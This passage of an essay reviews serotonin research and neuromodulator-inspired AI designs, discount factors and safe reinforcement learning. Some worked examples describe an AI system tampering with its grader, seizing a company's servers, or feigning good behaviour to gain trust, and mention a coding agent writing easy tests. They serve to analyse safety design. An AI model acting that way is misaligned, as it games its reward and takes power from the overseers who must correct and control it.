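Other projects rely more heavily on the names of the chemicals. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system for language-model agents with a "NeuromodulatorEngine" that has channels for dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine. Each channel has a resting level, bursts last five minutes, and dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. The engine calculates a learning rate and levels of exploration, patience and attention.

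In the production system, no other code reads any of these four numbers, so they can't affect its behaviour, as Bering acknowledges in a corrected version of the paper released after an audit. The mood in Fumarola and Ruan's training-only version couldn't affect behaviour for the same reason. The experiments that remove one component at a time use simulated stand-ins for the components, so they don't show that the engine would help if it were connected. The system's score of 47.7% on a 500-question memory test came from a much simpler program.

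Li, Milling and colleagues (2026), in *Neurotransmitters as a Missing Dimension in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that AI research as a whole has neglected these chemicals. They think artificial versions could help networks to keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. In their table, dopamine corresponds to TD errors, and serotonin to the discount factor and to smaller, steadier updates. One of their proposals makes the learning rate depend on the state of the network:

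new weight = old weight − learning rate × f(state) × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which changing the weight would increase the error. The function f could be almost anything, and the equation doesn't tie it to a particular chemical. Widely used training methods already adjust the size of each update from the recent history of gradients. Li and colleagues reply that these methods use statistics of the training process rather than the system's situation. That difference is real, but their paper has no experiments to test whether it helps. They describe their framework as a conceptual draft and call for tests on large, realistic problems.

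One way to judge such proposals is to replace "serotonin" with "discount factor" and see whether the argument loses anything. Lee and colleagues' learner would lose nothing, because its formulas specify what to measure and what to change, and the same is true of the mood inputs. In ZenBrain, the neuromodulator names suggest a working control system that the production code doesn't contain.

### What adjustable settings can do for safety

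A working mood input lets an operator make the same policy more careful within a few steps. Retraining takes longer, and swapping in a different model can change behavior unrelated to the danger. The operator can also test each setting in advance and block the ones that cause trouble. Fumarola and Ruan found that a very high cost gain can make the policy freeze, a high temperature makes it dither in narrow corridors, and a high reward gain with a low cost gain sends it down unsafe shortcuts.

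But the dial only changes how much weight the policy gives to rewards and costs that are already defined. If the designers of a household robot forgot to count broken glass as a cost, its cost stays at 0 even when the cost gain is doubled. The alarm would not go off either, because it relies on predictions of the same cost. Fumarola and Ruan acknowledge that they assume a cost function exists, whereas many real systems would have to infer costs from near misses or human feedback.

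Better settings can make a bad reward more dangerous. Suppose a system can get a reward of 3 now by doing its job, or 10 in twenty steps by tampering with the program that grades it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tampering is worth about 1.2 now, so the system does its job. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the tampering worth about 8.2, so the system tampers instead.

Fumarola and Ruan suggest that a second, learned system could eventually choose the mood, based on uncertainty or available energy. The system's designers would have to decide what to reward it for.

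## Serotonin and patience

In Doya's scheme, serotonin sets the discount factor, γ, so an animal with more serotonin should be more willing to wait for a reward. Researchers have since shown that activating serotonin neurons makes mice wait longer. It is less clear that a larger γ is the reason, because a mouse might also wait longer if it felt surer of the reward or if waiting became less unpleasant.

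### Now or later

A reward r that arrives after t steps is worth rγᵗ now. Suppose a learner can choose between a reward of 1 now and 3 after 20 steps. When γ is 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.36, so the learner takes the immediate reward. When γ is 0.99, the later reward is worth about 2.45, so the learner waits. The choice reverses at a γ of about 0.947, where 3γ²⁰ equals 1.

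A learner with a single discount factor γ doesn't switch its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Moving both rewards 30 steps further away multiplies both values by γ³⁰, so the larger value stays larger. People and animals often do switch, so a single γ describes their patience only roughly. Psychologists describe this switching with a different formula, in which a reward r after t steps is worth r/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. If k is 0.25, a reward of 3 after 20 steps is worth 0.5, so a person would choose a reward of 1 now instead. Thirty steps earlier, the smaller reward was worth 0.12 and the larger one 0.22, so the same person would have planned to wait for the larger one.

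Discounting can also reflect doubt that a reward will arrive. If a reward has a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, a learner that doesn't mind waiting should still multiply the reward's value by 0.9 for every step of delay. An animal that gives up early may be impatient, or it may have stopped believing that the reward will come.

### Serotonin neurons during a wait

The first direct evidence came from rats that moved between a food site and a water site. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and Doya (2011), in *Activation of the central serotonergic system*, measured serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus by microdialysis. The level was higher when the rats had to wait up to four seconds for each reward than when the rewards came immediately. Dopamine there did not change significantly. But microdialysis is too slow to show whether serotonin neurons were active during the wait.

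*The Role of Serotonin in the Regulation of Patience and Impulsivity* (2012) describes how the same researchers then recorded single neurons in rats. Each rat had to keep its nose in a hole until food or water arrived. On average, the neurons fired faster throughout the wait. They fired less when the rat was waiting only for a tone signalling that a reward was available. As the delay grew towards 12 seconds, the rats gave up more often, and the firing dropped before they pulled their noses out. The drop might have made the rats give up, or it might have happened because they had already stopped expecting a reward.

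The Miyazakis and Doya used optogenetics to test whether serotonin causes waiting. In their 2014 experiment, described in OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?*, mice waited longer when light activated their serotonin neurons during the wait. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018), in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, put the increase at about 30%. They add that the light worked best when the mice were deciding whether to keep waiting and had no effect early in the wait. This counts against the idea that serotonin simply makes time seem to pass faster.

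Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen (2015), working in a different laboratory, tested whether mice stay put because the stimulation is pleasant in *Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing*. Their mice waited for a tone that came after a random delay, and stronger or faster pulses of light made them wait longer. But the mice neither sought out nor avoided a chamber where they received the light, and pairing the light with one of two water ports didn't make them prefer that port. Only four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons took these preference tests, though the light did prolong waiting in the same animals.

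Fonseca and colleagues also considered whether serotonin slows behaviour in general, but this is a poor explanation. Although the mice moved more slowly to the reward port after stimulation, they reacted to the tone as quickly as before and spent no longer collecting their water.

### When food is likely but its timing is not

In 2018, Miyazaki and colleagues varied how likely the food was and how much the mice got. Food came after three seconds or not at all. On trials without food, the researchers measured how long the mice held on before giving up:

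| Chance of food | Pellets | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 75% | 2 | 7.84 s | 8.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 50% | 3 | 6.60 s | 6.85 s |
| 25% | 1 | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |

Stimulation had a significant effect only when the chance of food was 75%. The 50% tests used three mice, so they could have missed a small effect. The 25% results are more informative because a 25% chance of three pellets is worth the same on average as a 75% chance of one, and the delay was the same. A larger γ should have raised the value of both equally, but stimulation prolonged waiting only for the 75% chance of one pellet.

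Stimulation also lengthened the wait more when the timing of the food varied. With the chance of food at 75%, the increase was 12% when the food always came at six seconds, 11% when it always came at ten seconds, and 34% when it came at two, six or ten seconds. The ten-second delay alone therefore doesn't explain the larger increase.

Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that serotonin makes a mouse more confident that food is coming. In their model, the mouse starts each trial with an estimate of the probability that food will come, and lowers it as time passes without food. Suppose the estimate starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and the mouse gives up when the odds fall to 0.3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, it waits until 90% of deliveries would have arrived. If serotonin stimulation raises the initial estimate to 94%, the odds start at about 15.7 to 1, and the mouse waits until about 98% of deliveries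 would have arrived.

The extra waiting this produces increases with the spread of possible delivery times. If those times follow a bell curve, the mouse waits about 0.8 seconds longer when the standard deviation is one second and about 3.2 seconds longer when it is four seconds. The model can therefore explain why stimulation increases waiting more when the timing is uncertain.

To explain the effect of probability, Miyazaki and colleagues also have to assume that stimulation raises the mouse's belief mainly when that belief is already high. They acknowledge that this and several other assumptions are arbitrary. They also built the model after seeing the results.

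### Waiting, choosing and working

Serotonin neurons reach many parts of the brain. In *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020), the Miyazakis, Doya and colleagues used light to stimulate the ends of serotonin fibres in three regions, with five mice for each region. The table gives the average increase in waiting time when food came on 75% of trials. The first row shows the effect of stimulating the dorsal raphe nucleus in the same mice as the second row.

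| Site of stimulation | Food at 6 s | Food at 4, 6 or 8 s | Food at 2, 6 or 10 s | Food at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal raphe nucleus | 13% | 20% | 35% | 12% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 12% | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 1% | 7% | 12% | 1% |
| Nucleus accumbens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The orbitofrontal cortex helps predict outcomes, and the medial prefrontal cortex helps time intervals. The researchers could reproduce the results with a model in which each region forms its own estimate of whether food is still coming. A single γ for the whole brain doesn't explain the differences, though a modeller could give each region its own γ.

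The result for the nucleus accumbens is surprising because serotonin there does affect choices about delay. In *Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Control Intertemporal Choice under Trade-off*, Xu, Das and colleagues changed the activity of serotonin neurons while mice decided between rewards. Odours signalled what each option would bring, according to Xu's thesis, *Control of intertemporal choice by dorsal raphe serotonergic neurons*. Activating the neurons at the moment of decision made the mice choose a larger, later reward more often, and silencing them had the opposite effect. Manipulating the serotonin fibres in the nucleus accumbens had similar effects. Serotonin in this region may therefore help a mouse choose to wait without helping it keep waiting.

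These choices are the best evidence for a larger γ, because the mouse makes them before the delay starts. Evidence on choice from other experiments is mixed. The 2012 review by Miyazaki and colleagues cites a study in which lowering people's serotonin through their diet made them discount delayed rewards more steeply. Some rat studies found that depleting serotonin made the animals favour small immediate rewards, while others found no effect. Depletion more consistently made rats respond too early in tasks that required them to hold back.

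Raising serotonin may also make people wait longer. In *Effects of dopamine and serotonin on persistence for delayed rewards in humans*, Lempert, Zaneski and colleagues (2026) gave 42 young adults levodopa, a placebo and the antidepressant escitalopram on different occasions. Participants waited longer for rewards after escitalopram when the researchers adjusted for anxiety and treatment order. The result needs to be replicated because it appeared after these adjustments.

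If serotonin raises γ, it should also keep an animal working for a delayed reward. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* (Taira, Miyazaki et al., 2024) tested this with mice that had to press a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times for a pellet. On some trials no pellet came, however often they pressed. Activating serotonin neurons made the mice wait longer in a task where they only had to keep still, but it didn't make them press for longer. In a more detailed analysis that allowed for changes within and between sessions, mice with activated serotonin neurons pressed slightly less and more slowly before they first checked for food.

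Silencing the neurons in other mice shortened passive waiting but didn't change how long or how often they pressed. It also made them abandon the trial sooner after their last press. Taira and colleagues conclude that a change in the discount factor can't fully explain serotonin's role.

The comparison between waiting and pressing isn't perfect. Without stimulation, the mice pressed for about 49 seconds on trials without food but kept still for only 15. Pressing may have distracted them from the delay, or become rewarding in itself. An earlier foraging experiment also had the opposite result. Activating serotonin neurons made mice work longer and harder for water. That experiment used faster pulses of light, which may have released dopamine as well.

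Serotonin neurons in another region, the median raphe nucleus, may matter more for staying active. *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states* reports that suppressing these neurons made mice lose interest in objects more often, but activating them had no effect.

### Three explanations for the same patience

Suppose a reward of size r will arrive after t steps with probability p, and each step of waiting has a cost c. The value of waiting is then roughly:

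value of waiting = p × r × γᵗ − c × t

Suppose an animal can take a reward of 1 now or wait 20 steps for a possible reward of 3. If the probability p of getting the later reward is 0.8, the discount factor γ is 0.98 and the cost c of waiting is 0.04 per step, waiting is worth about 0.8, so taking the reward now is better. Raising γ to 0.99 makes waiting worth about 1.16, raising the animal's estimate of p to 0.95 makes it worth about 1.10, and halving c makes it worth about 1.20. Each change alone would make the animal wait, so an experimenter who saw only that choice couldn't tell which change had happened.

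All three explanations can also account for why uncertain timing strengthens the effect. A mouse that doesn't know when food is due may still expect it several seconds ahead, so a larger γ raises the value of continuing to wait. Greater confidence that food is coming takes longer to fade when the food could still arrive late. And because the benefit of waiting falls slowly when timing is uncertain, a small reduction in the penalty for waiting can make the mouse wait many seconds longer.

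Neither a larger γ nor a lower cost of waiting obviously explains why stimulation didn't prolong waiting for a 25% chance of three pellets, and the confidence model needed an extra assumption to explain it. The lever experiment supports a cost specific to keeping still, because a larger γ or more confidence should have prolonged pressing too. *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost* suggests that serotonin has a broader role in adapting to the costs of action, but that doesn't fit the lever results well.

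A better test would measure how many immediate pellets a mouse treats as equal to a later reward, with and without stimulation at the moment of choice. The experimenter would vary the reward's delay, size and certainty separately. With the numbers above, the three explanations predict these increases in the value of the later reward:

| Effect of stimulation | 3 after 10 steps | 3 after 20 steps | 6 after 20 steps | 3 after 20 steps, certain |
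|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ rises from 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Estimate of p rises from 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| c falls from 0.04 to 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Making the reward certain would remove the effect of confidence. Doubling the reward would double the effect of a larger γ but leave the effect of a smaller penalty for waiting unchanged. The experimenter could also let the mouse move around during some delays, to test whether the penalty comes from keeping still. Serotonin might have more than one of these effects, since Doya and colleagues now expect it to both slow discounting and increase confidence in reward.

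### Patient and impatient machines

Byrnes doubts that any of this matters for AI alignment. He thinks serotonin has different roles in different parts of the brain, none particularly relevant to alignment. A person can be patient while helping a friend or torturing a victim, and can act impulsively for good or bad ends. This is a strong argument about motives, because raising γ gives future reward more weight without changing what brings reward.

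However, a system's horizon, meaning how far ahead its rewards still count, also affects which harmful plans are worth carrying out, as in the earlier example of tampering with a grader. The effect is larger when the plan has an upfront cost and a lasting payoff. Suppose an AI system earns a reward of 1 per step for doing its job. It could instead spend five steps earning nothing while it takes control of the company's servers, and then earn 2 per step indefinitely:

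| γ | Value of doing the job | Value of taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 190 |

The reward function is equally bad in every row, but only the more patient systems have a reason to take control. They would also lose more if they were shut down. All this is compatible with Byrnes's view of serotonin, because designers can choose γ and test the results without knowing what serotonin does.

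The example also illustrates the basic argument for building short-horizon agents. Many of the plans that worry safety researchers require an early sacrifice, such as behaving well for months to gain people's trust. An agent that cares only about the next few steps gains nothing from such a plan.

But a short horizon weakens the effect of delayed penalties as well as delayed rewards. Suppose a system gains a reward of 2 now by skipping a safety check, and twenty steps later receives a penalty of 10 for the resulting accident. The penalty counts for about 1.2 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 8.2 when γ is 0.99, so only the more patient system does the check. A short horizon also doesn't prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately, and it makes a system worse at useful work that is rewarded much later.

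Letting people do the looking ahead can keep some of that usefulness. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind train an agent to maximize only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning could reward it for writing easy tests, because the program could then pass them more easily. Their method removed that incentive, but the agent can benefit only from foresight that the overseer has.

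Choosing a small γ for training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. As Turner's argument about reward suggests, a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the quantity that its training program calculated. It might learn a long-term goal because acting on that goal brought quick rewards. A language model is also trained on many long-term plans before reinforcement learning begins. Designers would therefore have to test how far ahead the finished system plans, including when a long-term plan would conflict with its instructions.

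## Serotonin as a signal of aversion or of value

Many neuroscientists have suspected that serotonin works against dopamine. Drugs that raise dopamine tend to make animals seek reward, while drugs that raise serotonin tend to hold them back. A burst of serotonin might therefore signal that things have gone worse than expected, the opposite of what a burst of dopamine is thought to signal. But many serotonin neurons fire more when reward is likely, and newer theories treat serotonin as a signal of how good the animal's situation is. Machines modelled on different theories would react to harm quite differently.

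### An opponent for dopamine

Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, started from a gap in the temporal-difference account of dopamine. The early models divided an animal's life into trials and added up the reward remaining in each. Outside the laboratory there are no trials, and a sum of all future reward may never stop growing. A discount factor keeps the sum finite. Another solution is to subtract the average reward per step, written r̄ ("r-bar"), from every reward:

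δ = r − r̄ + V(next) − V(now)

If food pellets worth 1 drop into a rat's cage at random, one every ten seconds on average, then r̄ is 0.1 per second. The rat can't predict the pellets, so V stays constant. The error is 0.9 in a second with a pellet and −0.1 in a second without one, and these add up to zero over ten typical seconds. Without r̄ or a discount factor, every pellet would give an error of +1 with no negative errors to offset it, and the learned value of the cage would rise forever. Subtracting r̄ also accounts for the reward the rat misses while doing something else, which is three pellets on average for every 30 seconds.

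Daw and colleagues proposed that bursts of dopamine carry the familiar part of the error, r + V(next) − V(now), and that the slow background level of serotonin carries r̄. They then added a mirror image for punishment:

| Kind of activity | Dopamine | Serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts | Prediction error for reward | Prediction error for punishment |
| Slow background level | Average punishment | Average reward |

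A chemical that signals aversion can also track average reward, r̄, because a high average makes each new reward less impressive. Daw and colleagues give the example of hungry people who receive Coco Pops at random moments. The first few delight them because r̄ is still zero. Later ones please them less as r̄ rises, and when the cereal stops, they are upset because r̄ is positive and they are receiving no reward.

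Using two chemicals also allows the brain to represent negative errors, even though neurons can't fire at a negative rate. In one version of the model, a missing reward of 1 raises serotonin by 0.8 and lowers dopamine by 0.2. Subtracting the change in serotonin from the change in dopamine gives the full error of −1.

Daw and colleagues called the serotonin burst for punishment speculative, because recordings offered only hints of it. They also noted that raising serotonin in the nucleus accumbens sometimes raised dopamine, which a simple opponent theory doesn't predict. The proposed slow signals have problems too. In 2007, Daw, Dayan, Yael Niv and Daphna Joel assigned average reward to the background level of dopamine rather than serotonin, to explain why animals work faster when rewards are plentiful. If serotonin did report average reward, more of it should make animals less willing to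 wait, because waiting would seem to forgo more reward. But stimulating serotonin neurons makes mice wait longer.

### Thoughts that lead somewhere bad

If serotonin signals punishment, it is puzzling that antidepressants that raise serotonin can improve mood. *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) offers an explanation. In its model, serotonin inhibits actions and trains of thought that are heading towards bad outcomes, rather than making those outcomes feel worse.

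Suppose half of a person's trains of thought end in something worth 4 and half in something worth −4, so the true average is 0. If inhibition cuts off three-quarters of the bad ones at a neutral point worth 0, the person experiences an average of 1.5 and comes to expect it. If serotonin then falls and the inhibition fails, the average drops to 0. The person's thoughts are now, on average, 1.5 worse than expected, and the disappointment continues until the expectation falls. The model can therefore explain why lowering serotonin might worsen mood mainly in people who had relied on the inhibition.

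The model also shows that avoiding bad thoughts makes a planner overestimate how well things will go, although the planner saves effort by never following a bad branch to its end.

*Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010) went further and called the 2002 account "not tenable". It argues that the account considers only the difference between reward and punishment, when the difference between acting and holding back also matters. Animals tend to approach rewards and freeze or withdraw when they expect punishment, so reward usually goes with acting and punishment with holding back. But sometimes an animal has to run to avoid a shock or keep still to earn food. Animals find some combinations very hard to learn. Daw and colleagues mention that animals can fail to learn to get a reward by backing away from the object that signals it.

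An experiment that rewards animals only for acting can't show whether a chemical affects reward or action. Researchers have therefore given people drugs that raise dopamine or serotonin and tested them on all four combinations of acting or not acting to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, report that the drugs had different but not opposite effects. The 2025 meta-analysis *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* likewise concludes that the two chemicals alter distinct processes. However, the drugs act on the whole brain for hours, so opposite effects in one small region could go undetected.

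### Changing both chemicals in one mouse

A direct test requires control of both chemicals in the same animal, which Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford achieved in a study published in *Nature* in November 2024. They bred mice in which they could target dopamine and serotonin neurons separately, and found that both types of neuron send fibres to the rear of the nucleus accumbens. When a mouse consumed a reward, dopamine there rose and serotonin fell.

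They then taught mice that a tone and a flashing light came before sugar water. During training, they used light of two colours to blunt the dopamine response and keep serotonin from falling. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*, changing both signals prevented the mice from learning, while changing only one weakened their performance. Weiler's article for Stanford, *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning*, makes the stronger claim that restoring either signal alone was not enough for learning. That is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, which describes the effects of changing one signal as modest.

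The researchers also produced the two signals artificially, pairing different parts of a box with a dopamine boost, a serotonin dip, or both. Cardozo Pinto told Weiler that when he walked in at the end, all the mice were on the side paired with both.

The fall in serotonin fits the 2002 model, in which an unexpected reward of 1 raises dopamine by 0.8 and lowers serotonin by 0.2. Dayan told The Transmitter that the study "partially recapitulates" that proposal. But the study doesn't show that serotonin signals punishment, because serotonin could fall after a reward without rising after a shock. Mice with both signals changed also drank less sugar water, so they may have learned less partly because they enjoyed the reward less.

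In a follow-up, *Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons*, Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced the opposition to D2 neurons by applying each chemical to slices of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine made D1 neurons fire more and D2 neurons fire less. Serotonin made D2 neurons fire more and had no significant effect on D1 neurons. Drugs that block two kinds of serotonin receptor abolished serotonin's effect on D2 neurons.

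To test whether this affects behaviour, Cardozo Pinto and colleagues disabled one of those receptors in either D1 or D2 neurons of living mice. They then gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in one part of a cage. Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin. Mice without the receptor in D2 neurons came to prefer that part of the cage more strongly than normal mice did. Losing the receptor in D1 neurons made no difference. Serotonin seems to limit how rewarding cocaine is by exciting D2 neurons, which dopamine inhibits.

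This is good evidence that serotonin acts as a brake on reward in one part of the striatum, but the finding may not hold elsewhere. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that serotonin's effect on another region, the lateral habenula, should increase dopamine activity. Malenka said that "deep down" he didn't believe his team had found a general principle.

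### Value and its rate of change

Recordings from serotonin neurons are hard to explain if serotonin signals aversion. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* compared how 23 serotonin neurons responded to cues. On average, the neurons fired most after a cue for reward, less after a neutral cue and least after a cue for punishment. But serotonin neurons also become more active when a punishment is delivered.

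Harkin and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*. They suggest that serotonin neurons signal value plus its rate of change. When value stays high, slow negative feedback wears the neurons' firing down, so they respond strongly to a change and more weakly to a steady level. In a simplified version, the signal is the present value plus the change since the last moment:

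| Event | Value before | Value after | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising reward begins | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A predicted reward begins | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A cue for punishment appears | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| A punishment ends | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row matters most. Once a puff of air in the face is over, the future looks better than it did a moment earlier, so the signal rises whether or not the animal expected the puff. The model therefore explains why surprise increases these neurons' response to rewards but not to punishments. Harkin and colleagues found that the model predicted recorded activity better than earlier theories based on reward, surprise or uncertainty.

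One possible reason these neurons fire more at a reward while serotonin falls in the nucleus accumbens is that different serotonin neurons supply different regions. Spring and Nautiyal (2024), in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, measured release in the dorsal striatum and linked it to how much a reward is worth. Serotonin could therefore fall in the nucleus accumbens and rise in the dorsal striatum.

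*Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, by the same group, looked for value signals in single neurons. The group reanalysed recordings from mice whose chance of getting water after an odour changed without warning every few dozen trials. Between trials, the neurons' firing reflected an average of past rewards, typically over about 100 trials, or 10 to 20 minutes. Most neurons that tracked this average fired more when it was high. This is close to what Daw and colleagues proposed for background serotonin in 2002, although the later group calls it value rather than an opponent signal.

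A mouse also gets less thirsty as it drinks, and over a long session thirst and a slow average of rewards can follow almost the same curve. When the researchers allowed for this, they estimated that about half of the 37 neurons tracked value and about four in ten tracked thirst, but the uncertainty was too large to tell which was more common. One reviewer objected that the model of thirst was too simple, because it assumed that every drink reduced thirst by the same amount. Another said there were too few neurons for a strong conclusion.

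The evidence linking the slow value signal to behaviour is even weaker. The mice's licking mostly reflected the last few trials, and thirst explained the slower changes in licking better than value did. A reviewer also noted that the researchers measured firing between trials but licking during the odours. The signal may be real, but nobody has shown what these mice used it for.

### Changing policy with the surroundings

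A slow estimate of how rich its surroundings are would help an animal decide what is worth its time. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people a game that depended on such an estimate. Players came across treasures worth 5, 10 or 50 points, and taking one meant missing the next opportunity. In rich periods half of the treasures were worth 50 points, and in poor periods half were worth 5. A third were worth 10 in both.

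Suppose each encounter takes one unit of time and taking a treasure uses another. In a rich period, a captain who takes only the 50-point treasures earns about 16.7 points per unit, so using a unit to gain 10 points is a waste. In a poor period, the same policy earns only 6.9, and also taking the 10-point treasures raises this to 7.6. Whether to take a 10-point treasure therefore depends on r̄, as it would for Daw's average-reward learner.

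People took the 10-point treasure more often in poor periods, though nobody told them when one had begun. Brain scans showed a change in the dorsal raphe nucleus when a player switched policy for a treasure. For the 10-point treasure, the change was significant only when the switch suited the surroundings, such as starting to take the treasure in a poor period. The scans showed no such signal for policy switches in the dopamine regions.

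The researchers had also tested whether the dorsal raphe causes changes of this kind. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025), four monkeys accepted or skipped offers of juice. Their behaviour alternated between a motivated state, in which they accepted most offers, and an unmotivated one. Activity in the dorsal raphe changed when a monkey lost motivation. When the researchers disrupted the dorsal raphe with ultrasound, the monkeys changed state less often and spent more time motivated. Their state also depended less on the quality of recent offers.

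The last of these effects is the most convincing, because ultrasound aimed at a dopamine region or at the cortex didn't produce it. The evidence on how often the monkeys changed state is weaker, because disrupting the cortex also made changes rarer, and the further reduction from disrupting the dorsal raphe narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither scanning nor ultrasound can single out serotonin neurons from the other cells in the dorsal raphe.

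The monkeys also differed from people in becoming more willing, rather than less, to accept an offer in rich periods. Priestley and colleagues suggest that an animal unsure of its future may benefit from concentrating its effort in good times. If so, the dorsal raphe might help an animal change policy without determining which policy suits a rich or poor environment.

### Four designs for one robot

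Engineers who copied these theories would build different machines. Consider a delivery robot that earns reward for each parcel and has just knocked into a pedestrian:

| Idea copied from the brain | What happens after the collision |
|---|---|
| A prediction error for punishment | The route loses value, but enough parcels can make up for it |
| Inhibition of bad thoughts | The planner stops considering plans that might end in a collision |
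| Value plus its rate of change | The signal rises as soon as the collision is over |
| Policy change with the richness of the surroundings | Little changes unless deliveries have been going badly for some time |

If an engineer used the signal in the third row as a harm alarm, it would read about the same after the collision as after a successful delivery. The design in the fourth row makes a system less choosy when reward is scarce. This is sensible for a captain who meets few gold medallions, but a coding agent built the same way might accept a shoddy fix on a hard project that it would have rejected on an easy one.

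Some of this advice doesn't depend on findings about the brain. Computer scientists had developed average-reward learning by the early 1990s, and Daw and colleagues borrowed it from them. Subtracting the average reward, r̄, also doesn't change the system's goals, just as Tomasik's subtraction of 100 from every reward doesn't.

### A separate channel for harm

The theories give less support than they seem to for the idea that a system should handle harm separately from reward. In the 2002 model, dopamine and serotonin carry separate signals, but the brain subtracts one from the other and learns from the result, so a reward of 10 with a punishment of 8 has the same effect as a reward of 2. Harkin and colleagues combine rewards and punishments in a single value, and the experiments on changing policy involved no punishment.

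Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain might keep more information by storing predictions of reward and punishment separately and subtracting one from the other only when it needs a total. An option with a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted punishment of 8 has the same total as one with 2 and 0, but the separate predictions would show that only the first is dangerous. Someone would still have to decide how the system should use that extra information.

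Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Efficiency in Human Decision-Making*, gave it a specific use. They point out that a learner with a single total can accept early injuries for the sake of later gains. They added a separate fear memory, which biases the learner against actions associated with harm. A simple version scores each action like this:

score = (1 − w) × learned value − w × fear

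Suppose a shortcut has a learned value of 6 and a fear of 10, while a safe route has a value of 4 and no fear. When w, the weight on fear, is 0.2, the shortcut scores 2.8 and the safe route 3.2, so the learner takes the safe route. When w is 0.05, the shortcut scores 5.2 and the safe route 3.8, so the learner takes the shortcut. In simulations, a fixed fear bias made learning safer but could greatly reduce reward. A bias that was strong while outcomes were uncertain and weakened as they became predictable worked best. People's choices and reaction times in a task with painful shocks fitted this flexible version, in what the researchers call a basic test.

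The method is useful for a learner that risks hurting itself, but less reassuring when the harm falls on others. Once a robot has learned exactly how often its shortcut injures people, it is no longer uncertain, so its fear would lose influence when it understood the danger best. Learning fear from experience also requires at least one bad experience, and some accidents are too serious to happen even once. A learner that always avoids a place also can't discover that it has become safe, much as the planner that cuts off bad thoughts never learns where they lead.

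Safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that tries to limit harm during training and use, usually sets a limit instead. The learner maximizes reward while keeping expected cost, a separate measure of harm, below a fixed amount. One common method maximizes

reward − λ × cost

and raises λ (lambda) for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. Say a risky route earns 10 with a 40% chance of a collision, a safe route earns 6 with a 5% chance, and the limit is 10%. With λ at 5, the risky route scores 8 and the safe one 5.75, so the learner breaks the limit and λ goes up. At 12, the scores are 5.2 and 5.4, and the learner switches to the safe route. If the risky route earned 100, λ would simply keep rising until the safe route won. A fixed penalty wouldn't adapt in this way.

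This approach did not come from serotonin research. Eitan Altman's textbook on the mathematics, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, appeared in 1999, three years before the opponent theory. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues applied the method to language models, training one network on people's judgements of helpfulness and another on their judgements of harm. The separate cost prediction that lets Fumarola and Ruan's game-playing policy become cautious comes from the same tradition.

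A separate channel for harm is therefore good engineering advice even if every theory of serotonin is wrong. Unlike a change to the learning rate, a separate channel can also affect what a system pursues, because a limit on harm rules out plans that a single total would allow. But as with the mood inputs, designers have to define harm themselves. The researchers who studied fear avoided this problem by using electric shocks, which people already dislike.

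## Rewards based on bodily needs

People dislike electric shocks and babies like sweet tastes without having to learn to. Theories of dopamine and serotonin take such likes and dislikes as given. Evolution shaped these preferences by favouring animals that left more offspring, but a hungry cat wants food and has no idea of leaving offspring. AI designers face a similar gap between the result they want and the events they choose to reward.

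### Choosing a reward function for its results

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) treats the reward function as something to search for, given a learner, a set of environments and a measure of success called fitness. The *optimal reward function* is the one that gives the learner the highest average fitness across those environments, and it need not resemble fitness itself.

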